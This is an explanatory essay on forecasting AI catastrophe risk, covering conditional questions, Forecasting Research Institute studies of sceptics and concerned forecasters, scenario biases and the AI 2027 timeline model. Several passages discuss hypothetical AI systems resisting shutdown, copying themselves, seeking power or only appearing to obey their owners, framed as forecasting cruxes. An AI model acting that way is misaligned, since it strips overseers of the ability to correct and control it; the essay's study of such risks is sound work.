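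The work took a lot of effort. Besides the interviews and the writing, each rating took a superforecaster 20 minutes, and the experts were much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future. Ruth and Omar have an easier job, because they already have a branch point and only need to find out how much it matters to two people.

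### Why good branch points make bad questions

Scenario writers like dramatic events, which are often too unlikely to be informative. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, one question asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. The median sceptic said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, but gave the two disasters only a 0.25% chance of happening. The question's median value to the sceptics was 0.01% of the maximum. *Conditional Trees* had the same problem, even though its interviewers had asked for events with at least a 10% chance. Rare events are still worth watching for, because they would be good reasons to raise the alarm. But Ruth and Omar will probably reach 2030 without seeing one, and will have learned almost nothing from its absence.

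Readers can also easily mistake a conditional forecast for a claim about cause. Suppose Ruth says that her estimate would rise if the United States passed strict AI laws. She may think that the laws would help, but that Congress would pass them only after something frightening had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of their participants reasoned like this, taking into account everything the event would reveal about the world. This is the right way to look for a crux but the wrong way to choose a policy, since a politician who saw only Ruth's numbers might conclude that regulation is dangerous.

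Two people can even draw opposite conclusions from the same event. One question in *Conditional Trees* asked whether the world would still have no aligned AGI in 2070. If the answer were "yes", the experts, who were worried about AI, would on average multiply their estimate of the risk by 1.5, presumably because they pictured AGI that nobody had managed to align. The superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that this group pictured a world with no AGI at all. A better version would ask first whether AGI exists, and then whether it is aligned.

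Questions with related answers can be worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose Ruth and Omar write a second question, about whether AI makes research at least ten times faster. Efficient experiments would be the main reason for such a speed-up, so once they know the answer to the first question, they would learn little more from the second. To estimate how much more, they have to forecast each combination of answers. Two yes-or-no questions have four combinations, and four questions have 16.

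McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four top questions. On their own, the four events would have multiplied the superforecasters' estimates by averages of about 13, 23, 1.9 and 2.4. The product of these factors is more than 1,300, which would turn an estimate of 0.25% into an impossible 300% or more. When the superforecasters considered all four events together, the factor was 10.7. Outliers and the way the researchers calculated the averages explain part of the difference, but it still shows that combining separate answers can be badly misleading.

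A resolution rule can also fail to capture what matters in the story. Both camps in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* cared whether AI systems with different goals tend to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from being shut down. But they learned nothing from a question that asked for four peer-reviewed examples of this by 2030. One participant explained that such examples would not be very hard to produce. Even when the rule is clear, people can imagine different events. If the question is whether an AI system will resist being shut down, Ruth may picture a system that holds off a government, while Omar pictures a laboratory demonstration that barely meets the criteria. To check for this, they can each describe the least impressive event that would count as a "yes" and say what they would think if that was all that happened.

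### When the answer arrives

A conditional forecast is partly a guess about one's own future reaction, and people can guess wrong. In 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether AI would solve any of several famous mathematical problems by 2030, including the Millennium Prize problems and the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. Neither group expected the result to change its estimate of catastrophe much. The concerned group's median estimate would be 20% if AI solved one of the problems and about 24% if it did not, while the sceptics' would be 0.12% and 0.10%.

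In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI system Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. Kai Williams reported the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) and asked in the subtitle whether it is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In September OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations. The answer to the 2023 question is therefore almost certainly "yes", about three years before the deadline.

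Researchers could now ask the participants for new estimates. McCaslin and colleagues proposed doing this for their own questions from 2030 onwards. If the participants say the proof has changed their minds a great deal, the question was more informative than they had realised. The researchers would need to ask about the proof specifically, because much else has happened in AI since 2023.

### Conditional pairs

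Metaculus (2023) lets anyone publish questions of this kind as a "conditional pair", which links a parent question to a child question. In its example, the parent is whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would have at least 5% of the market by March 2024, and the child is whether the market value of Google's owner, Alphabet, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave the fall a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it did not. A conditional pair can show that two people disagree about how the two events are connected, even when their separate forecasts for Bing and Alphabet match.

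Metaculus scores only the forecast for the branch that happens. If Bing stays below 5%, the 56% forecast is never tested. Conditional prediction markets have the same weakness, because traders get their money back when the condition isn't met. When a condition has a 2% chance of being met, forecasters have little reason to think hard about what would follow, although that may be what Ruth and Omar want to know.

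The Forecasting Research Institute posted its four most informative indicators in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* series (2024), pairing each with the question about human extinction. The series closes in July 2100, so few of today's forecasters will live to see their scores, and almost nobody will if the extinction question resolves "yes".

Ruth and Omar can get feedback sooner if they replace the distant child question with one about the next event in the story. In Ruth's scenario, efficient experiments lead to a backlog of safety reviews, and the board then lets the AI systems build on unchecked work. The parent can stay their question about experiments, and the child can ask whether, by the end of 2031, a leading company admits to having used an AI system in its research before finishing the system's safety review. They would know within a few years whether this part of the story had happened,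 but they would still need a separate forecast of how much that admission would change their estimates of catastrophe.

### Questions from a language model

Writing good questions takes so much work that McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving some of it to language models. In a small early test, a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task wrote questions that were, on average, more informative than those written by people. At a 2023 session at Manifest, a forecasting conference, half the participants wrote questions that would help answer a harder one, such as what share of the world's married couples would be same-sex in 2050. The other half judged the questions by making forecasts, without knowing that the model had written some of them.

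That result comes from *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay based on joint work by a Metaculus employee and Rajashree Agrawal. The essay describes the test as very small and doesn't give the number of participants. Models have improved greatly since GPT-3.5, so a current one could probably draft dozens of questions from Ruth's scenario in a few minutes. She and Omar would still have to forecast them, since the value of a question depends on their beliefs. They would also have to discard any that overlap with the ultimate question. For example, "Will AI kill half of humanity by 2090?" would score very well but wouldn't help them understand why they disagree.

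### Comparing whole models

A list of questions that all lead to the same outcome assumes that Ruth and Omar divide the world into the same events. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* proposes comparing whole models instead. Each draws a diagram of the events that would change their estimate of the outcome, then adds the events that would change their estimates of those events, and assigns probabilities. They then swap diagrams, and each fills in the other's with their own probabilities.

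Ruth's diagram might run from efficient experiments to unreviewed advances to a reckless board. Omar's might have a single box labelled "competent institutions", which covers boards, insurers and regulators. He sees questions about boards and regulators as nearly the same, while Ruth thinks a careful regulator could easily coexist with a reckless board. By filling in each other's diagrams, they can find out whether they disagree about how likely something is, how much it matters, or which things tend to happen together. A related essay, *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, argues that forecasters' reasons and models are often more valuable than their final numbers, and that most of them get lost.

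The Metaculus employee and Agrawal don't require a forecaster's conditional answers to be consistent with the original forecast. They treat a change as a sign that the event is informative, for example when someone starts at 10%, thinks about the event, and then gives answers that imply 13%. The change may instead come from an arithmetic mistake, and their version of the formula would give the event credit either way. Ruth and Omar can keep both their first and corrected answers, and ask what caused each correction.

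A full diagram soon becomes too large to fill in, because ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 combinations and nobody has a separate opinion about each. Ruth and Omar could start with the three or four boxes where their numbers differ most, and leave the connections between the others blank until either person thinks one matters.

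## Having sceptics and concerned forecasters work together

Ruth and Omar can both forecast a question without agreeing on how they will respond to the answer. If an evaluator reports that AI systems choose experiments badly, Ruth could still say that the evaluator tested the wrong systems. Adversarial collaboration makes this objection harder to raise, because people who disagree run a joint study under rules they settle before anyone knows the result.

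### The rules

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew up an early version of the rules. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) revised them in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, after using the method in a dispute of their own:

1. Anyone tempted to attack a rival's paper first considers proposing joint research. If the dispute is deep, they ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter.
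2. The two sides agree on a first study. Each says which results would change their mind, at least somewhat, and how they would interpret a result they did not expect. The arbiter writes this down.
3. If they disagree about unpublished data, the first study includes a repeat of that work.
4. They accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more.
5. They publish one article together. If they still disagree, each adds a separate discussion, with a length limit set beforehand.
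6. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
7. Everyone works to agreed deadlines, because delays cause quarrels.
8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish, and the editor learns that demands for major revisions could make the joint article impossible.

The three called this a new method, but acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done something similar.

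Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig themselves disagreed about how people respond to a description of a woman called Linda, a bright former student activist. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that people give higher estimates for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought some people read "and" as adding two groups together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He proposed the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted that the error would disappear, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data.

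In the first experiment, each group of students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda were high school teachers and how many fitted one other description, which varied by group. The average was 25 for bank tellers and 40 for Hertwig's phrase, as Kahneman had predicted. In his extra study, Hertwig removed the question about teachers, and the averages became 21 and 22, as he had predicted. In his, Kahneman added five other occupations and hobbies, and the error returned, with averages of 14 and 23.

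Neither Hertwig nor Kahneman had expected the other items on the page to matter so much. They still disagreed about why, but Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only part of the explanation, and Kahneman accepted that people avoid the error under some conditions. Mellers and colleagues advise judging a collaboration by whether it produces surprising results and new ideas to test, since the two sides may never agree.

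That matches what other participants report. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and about 41% said it was complicated.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The Forecasting Research Institute applied the idea to AI risk after an earlier attempt at persuasion failed. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Critics said that participants had not engaged enough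 and that the tournament had lacked people who could make a good case for worrying.

For the follow-up in April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. They also chose 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, starting with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

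The researchers paid the participants by the hour for eight weeks of work. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The project produced about 250 ideas. The participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions, and about an hour on each of four others.

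| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The discussions may have had little to do with the concerned group's five-point fall. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three cited the growing response to AI risk from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without talking to opponents.

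### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues organised their findings around four possible explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two sides had not understood each other. In a survey at the end, everyone listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. Both groups wrote that the sceptics' case rests on the number of things that must go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence, and that the concerned forecasters' case rests on fast progress, the difficulty of alignment and the incentives for companies to be careless.

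This is moderate evidence that the disagreement isn't a simple misunderstanding. It is only moderate because the researchers compared the lists themselves, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. A person can also repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

### Disagreements about the years to 2030

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things in the near future. The best shared crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". One of two versions of this question was the best way to narrow the disagreement for 49 of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The next best question came first for only seven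 pairs.

A sceptic and a concerned participant, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, show how the median pair would react:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance, Yael gives it 31.5%, and the researchers use a compromise of about 22%. Weighting the last two gaps by that compromise gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, a fall of about 1.2 points. Their figure matches the result of calculating the 5.35% reduction on a logarithmic scale, as their measure of disagreement requires, and then applying it to the gap in points.

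Blake's forecast would hardly change whatever the evaluator found, and the gap with Yael would narrow only if the evaluator found nothing and Yael became less worried. The median sceptic would react more strongly to a positive finding, moving from 0.1% to 1%, but gives such a finding only a 1% chance. The concerned participants disagreed about whether it would raise or lower their forecasts. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer, while others thought it would show that testing works and might prompt governments to act.

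Apart from this question, the groups' cruxes had little in common. Many sceptics doubted that anything could kill everyone quickly, so they wanted to know whether technologies capable of it were on the way. They also doubted that AI systems would seek power by default, so they would find it informative if a developer had to shut one down for seeking power. The concerned participants already expected dangerous systems and wanted to know whether anyone could align them. If experts they trusted agreed on a theoretical solution by 2030, their median estimate would fall to 2%, while the sceptics' median would not change.

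The most informative question for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. The concerned group's median would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would ignore such a change. The sceptics' median would rise to 1% if the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction reached 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mostly treating a change in their peers' views as a sign of new information, which is reasonable. But such a question is a poor crux, because it does not specify what the information would be. Ruth could ask the five researchers what would make them halve their estimates, and write questions about their answers.

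### Why economic growth was a weak crux

The median participant in each group would learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from whether American economic growth averaged at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, even though people often argue about AI's economic effects. Many saw no clear link between growth and the risk. Many also thought 4% growth would not be very surprising, and some pointed to the 1980s or the late 1990s.

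A question about very fast economic growth divided the two groups more usefully. The concerned group's median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, against 2% for the sceptics, and every concerned participant gave a higher chance than every sceptic. But the participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four would not change. Some thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, while others thought nobody could get that much useful work out of AI systems without controlling them.

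The question therefore combines two futures that a pair of scenarios could separate. AI makes the economy grow by 15% in a year in both, but in one the systems do what their owners ask, and in the other they only appear to do so.

### Disagreements about the next thousand years

The third explanation was that the groups expected different things in the long run. They agreed more than the headline estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

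The sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. The last few tasks might need people for a long time, as with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and AI might run out of useful data. Societies might also not use powerful AI widely, either by choice or because it is too expensive. The median sceptic gave that outcome a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

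The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale:

| When one of these first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%. Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the study's headline result, that the concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%.

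Two changes to the question produced this agreement. On the original question, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics', a gap of 20 percentage points. Including milder disasters while still stopping at 2100 reduces the ratio to about five but widens the gap to 27 points. Extending the period to 3023 then narrows the gap to ten points, because the sceptics expect much of the trouble after 2100. Omar may therefore share more of Ruth's worry than you would guess from his 3%. But nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years, and many participants stressed how uncertain their long-term forecasts were.

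The wording also affects who counts as a sceptic. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary broadly shared the concerned group's estimates but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome. The reader also asked whether AI would count as having replaced humans if people chose to follow AI advisers that served them well.

### Different starting points

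The last explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see a dangerous system first.

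"Worldview" can cover several kinds of disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about conversations on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises of the AI debate into definitions, facts, causes and moral judgements. The dispute over AI advisers is about a definition, and the one over large mammals is about causes. The disagreement over how far to trust a long argument is about evidence, which is not one of the four categories. Ruth and Omar could investigate it by checking how well such arguments have predicted events in other fields.

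### How the near-term forecasts fared

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. That tournament had 169 participants, including the 11 people who later became the sceptics, so its results are only indirect evidence about the smaller study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

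The results would not justify Ruth in concluding that the experts are also right about catastrophe. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The correlations between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

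The surprise about AI weakens the sceptical argument that powerful AI is a long way off, but the sceptics in the 2023 study already expected powerful AI by 2100. It does much less to weaken the arguments that people will keep control of AI or that killing everyone is hard.

Most of that study's questions have 2030 deadlines. AI has since settled the one about famous mathematical problems, but neither group had expected to learn much from it.

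### Why so few people changed their minds

The design partly explains the result. Kahneman and Hertwig saw the results of three experiments, while the participants in 2023 chose tests whose results would mostly arrive years later. Someone who says that a finding in 2030 would change their mind has no reason to change it in 2023. It is more informative that nobody found a question whose answer was likely to close much of the gap.

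The sceptics' expected changes were small partly because their starting estimates were so low. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1%. Small expected changes therefore don't show that the sceptics were stubborn. Many would have raised their estimates a lot after a demonstration of dangerous abilities, but they did not expect to see one by 2030.

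This weakens the interpretation that the groups' worldviews are too deep-seated for any near-term evidence to change. That interpretation could still be right, since the groups understood each other's arguments and disagreed about what kinds of argument to trust. But the study could show that 2030 is too soon for such evidence only if its questions were close to the best available, and there are good reasons to doubt that they were.

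Participants spent only ten minutes on most questions and considered them one at a time, so the results don't show how they would react if several surprising things happened together. Some questions, such as the one about economic growth, also combined futures that participants interpreted in opposite ways. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong pointed out that, for the largest models, one listed criterion was much harder to meet than the rest and would take a team of human engineers.

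Looking for tests that both sides can forecast can produce weak questions. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness. Because the researchers needed experiments on which every theory made a prediction, they could end up testing something peripheral to all of them. A question about AI in 2030 may have the same fault if the sceptics' real reasons for doubt concern the following century.

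The format may have failed as well. The sceptics put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group, and most of the discussion took place on a forum. The institute asks whether smaller groups that work well together, meet in person and have help from researchers would do better. The 2022 tournament lasted twice as long and had the same result, which suggests that extra time alone is not enough. Someone would have to change either the format or the questions, while keeping the other the same, to tell which was the problem.

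### Adding stories

The participants did not write full rival scenarios. The institute says it is an open question how much the various "stories" of AI going well or badly matter within each group.

The sceptics' dates show where written scenarios would be most useful. Their medians imply that AI will probably do nearly all mental work better than people by 2100, but will not become the main force in the world for another 350 years. A sceptic's scenario would have to describe some of those years, including who still makes the decisions in 2150 and why they have not handed them to better systems. A concerned writer would have to explain how an AI system would kill people in remote places, and why it would go to that trouble. One concerned participant listed, among the sceptics' best arguments, the lack of a concrete story of how everyone would die. Another listed the reply that a story about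 how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for estimating its probability.

The effort need not be greater than in 2023. If the median hours were typical, the 22 participants worked for about 1,200 hours in total. The same time would allow 20 pairs to work for 30 hours per person, under rules like these:

1. Each pair consists of one sceptic and one concerned participant, and they choose an arbiter together. Both record their estimates and reasons privately.
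2. The organiser randomly assigns ten pairs to write stories and ten to exchange lists of reasons, with the same hours and the same help.
3. The story writers work separately from an agreed set of present facts. They continue until the catastrophe happens, or until they can explain why it no longer threatens.
4. Each person marks the first event they reject in the other's story or list, and says what they would expect instead.
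5. The arbiter turns these points into questions. At least one must resolve within six months, and both people write down how they would interpret each answer.
6. They forecast the questions singly and in combination. Each may then propose one replacement, as Kahneman's rules allow.
7. After the first answer arrives, they give new estimates, and the arbiter compares their reactions with what they wrote. They publish the results together, with separate comments if they still disagree.

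A language model could help the arbiter with the fifth step. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to extract two camps' claims, find their central disagreements and draft experiments. The camps disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The researchers refined the drafts and ran two experiments, which showed that people overestimate more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. The camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results. The team did not compare this with a collaboration without AI, so the convergence may be due to the experiments alone.

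The proposed trial would mainly measure how much of each pair's disagreement their best question is expected to remove. With ten pairs in each half, the organiser could detect only a large difference between the halves. If the pairs who wrote stories found questions expected to remove 20% or 30% of their disagreement while the others stayed near 5%, poor questions would be the most likely explanation for the 2023 result. If both halves did equally well, the stories would not have been worth writing. If both stayed near 5%, the case for a deeper difference in worldview would be stronger.

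## Keeping probabilities in view when a story is vivid

The story writers in that trial would each spend many hours imagining one future in detail. That could make that future seem more likely to them even if they learned nothing new about the world, and reading the story could have the same effect on others.

### Why detail misleads

Suppose Ruth's scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. Every step looks likely as she writes it, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. At 70% per step, it would be under 3%. This follows from the conjunction rule, in which P(B | A) is the chance of B if A happens:

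P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The last number can't be more than 1, so adding an event can never make a story more likely.

Omar can misuse the same rule. The 11% is the chance of Ruth's exact path, and other paths may lead to the same catastrophe. Suppose that whenever one of her steps fails, there is an even chance that some other event has the same effect. The chance of getting past each stage is then 90%, and the chance of the catastrophe is 35%. Someone who divides an outcome into enough steps and ignores the other paths can make almost anything look improbable.

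People broke this rule in Kahneman and Tversky's study of Linda, the former student activist. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) calls the mistake the conjunction fallacy and describes professional forecasters making it at a conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%, although the second scenario covers only some of the ways the first could happen.

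Mentioning the invasion seems to have raised the estimate by giving forecasters a reason for the break. No forecaster saw both descriptions, so none could notice the contradiction. Readers of a published scenario are in the same position, because they see only the detailed version.

In 1982, Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can imagine it happening, which they called the simulation heuristic. John Carroll had reported a similar effect in 1978. Before the 1976 presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did. Carroll's subjects only had to imagine a result, but a scenario writer also has to explain how it comes about.

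Derek Koehler reviewed this kind of research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He concluded that people who explain or imagine a possibility temporarily treat it as true, which affects how they see the problem, interpret evidence and decide what to look for next. To write her third chapter, Ruth has to treat the reckless board in her second chapter as settled. If she then reads about a careless AI company, she may count the report as support for her story without asking how many careful companies never made the news.

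Tversky and Koehler put part of this into a formula in 1994. Their support theory holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description of the same event can seem more likely. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for A, the judged probability of A rather than B is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

In one experiment, students estimated a 58% chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers of 22%, 18% and 33% added to 73%. Breaking the category into parts, which psychologists call unpacking, reminded people of causes they would otherwise have overlooked.

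Ruth's original 20% would correspond to a support of 20 for catastrophe and 80 for everything else. If writing out three kinds of catastrophe raises the 20 to 30, her estimate becomes 30/110, or 27%. The new estimate could be better if she had forgotten a real danger, but the formula gives the same result if she has only described a familiar one in more detail.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether imagining several futures improves experts' forecasts, and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Consultants had been selling such exercises as a cure for overconfidence. Tetlock asked political experts to imagine, in increasingly specific stories, how Canada might break up and how Japan's economy might develop. In one story, Quebec secedes and the rest of the country fragments, with the Maritime provinces trying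 to stay with Ontario while Alberta explores closer ties with the United States.

Before the exercise, people's probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's account in Econlib (2006). The experts had assigned probability to each new story without taking enough away from the others.

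Tetlock distinguished between hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes were better forecasters in most of his research, but these exercises affected them more. Hedgehogs dismissed the odd stories, which protected them in this case. In a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that the effect was also stronger for specialists than for other well-informed people, and for stories of change than for stories in which things stayed the same. Adding detail to the stories made the effect worse.

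When the two groups learned that their probabilities didn't add up to 100%, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the relative odds they had given during the exercise. Suppose a fox first gives a united Canada 60% and a break-up 40%. After imagining four kinds of break-up, the fox still gives a united Canada 60% but gives the four break-ups 98% in total. Dividing everything by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, but a united Canada now has 38% and a break-up has 62%, so the inflated estimate has made a break-up the fox's main forecast.

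It is less certain that the exercises reduced the forecasts' accuracy. Caplan reports that they raised the probabilities of events that did not happen, but LeCompte says the evidence on accuracy is limited. Canada is also a single case. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so raising the chance of secession was not obviously foolish, although probabilities that add up to 158% would have been wrong whatever Quebec decided.

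Experts make the same mistake about the past. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics think about ways history could have gone differently. Those with strong theories tended to reject the idea that events had nearly gone another way. Many could surprise themselves by working through particular what-ifs, but the more effort they put in, the more they risked assigning too much probability to too many alternatives.

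Readers of a branching scenario go through much the same exercise. If Ruth writes four ways to lose control of AI and one way to keep it, Omar might find each disaster slightly believable and give the four a much higher total probability than he would have given "loss of control" as a single category. Open-minded specialists are most at risk of this error, and they are also the readers Ruth most wants.

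### Why AI 2027 was not a forecast of 2027

The title of AI 2027 gives a year, and many readers took it as the date by which the writers thought AGI would probably arrive. It was their modal date, the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not, ranged from 2028 to 2031. An invented forecast shows how the two can differ:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
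|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 12% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | |

The forecast's mode is 2027 and its median is 2029. Someone with this forecast could write an honest story in which AGI arrives in 2027 and still think there was a 72% chance that it would take longer.

Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their website in November 2025 to clarify their forecast. They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their modal year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. Most of the early audience had already visited the site and left by then. The AI Futures Project had counted almost a million visitors in the first few weeks.

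The project's reply to Yitz's story about a trade war and an invasion of Taiwan explains why detailed stories tend to predict events too early. In its example, a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. A writer who always chooses the most likely next event will leave out all three. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, which leaves a 66% chance of at least one. A story with no interruptions can therefore be the best guess at every step and still be a poor guide to when the ending will come.

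The 66% depends on the shocks being independent, which they probably aren't. A war over Taiwan would very likely crash the market, and a crash could lead to street protests. If the three always happened together, the chance of at least one would be only 30%. The project was right that possible shocks push the median later, but the size of the delay depends on how the shocks are linked and how long each one lasts.

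A shock can also sound more important than it is. The technology writer Azeem Azhar worried that Donald Trump's tariffs would disrupt the scenario's schedule, and calculated that they could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15–17%. The project replied that the computing used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. On that trend, a 16% increase in cost offsets about six weeks of growth. The project allowed for a delay of a few months and thought a full recession might matter more.

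The team's forecasts kept changing after the story was published, and by November 2026 they were close to the story's dates. People who misread the title may therefore turn out to be closer to the truth than people who looked up the medians. But they would still have been wrong about what the team believed in April 2025, and so about how much they disagreed with the team.

### The model behind the dates

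Critics also questioned the calculations that made 2027 look plausible. One of the team's two forecasting models extended the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, where length is the time a task takes a person. In its "superexponential" version, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes five months. The second takes 4.5, the third takes 4.05, and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is:

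5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This never exceeds 50 months, however large *n* becomes. Under the model, AI systems therefore reach tasks of unlimited length in just over four years, almost regardless of where they start. A system that can do 15-minute tasks needs 16 doublings to reach tasks that would take a person eight years of full-time work, which takes about 41 months. A system a million times worse, limited to tasks that take less than a thousandth of a second, needs 36 doublings and gets there in about 49 months. With a constant doubling time of five months, the worse system would take over eight years longer than the better one.

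Peter Johnson, a commenter on Reddit and LessWrong, complained that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years under this model. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had built the trend quickly and roughly, and that it did not work for arbitrary starting points. It defended the trend for current AI systems, which it thought had been improving at an increasing rate, and argued that the reasons for expecting this would not apply to the sloth. It also agreed to explain more clearly how much the assumption affected the results. It said it had based its own views more on the second model, which estimated how long AI would take to master a set of research tasks and then to close the remaining gap with real work. The team had added the first model late, as a simpler alternative.

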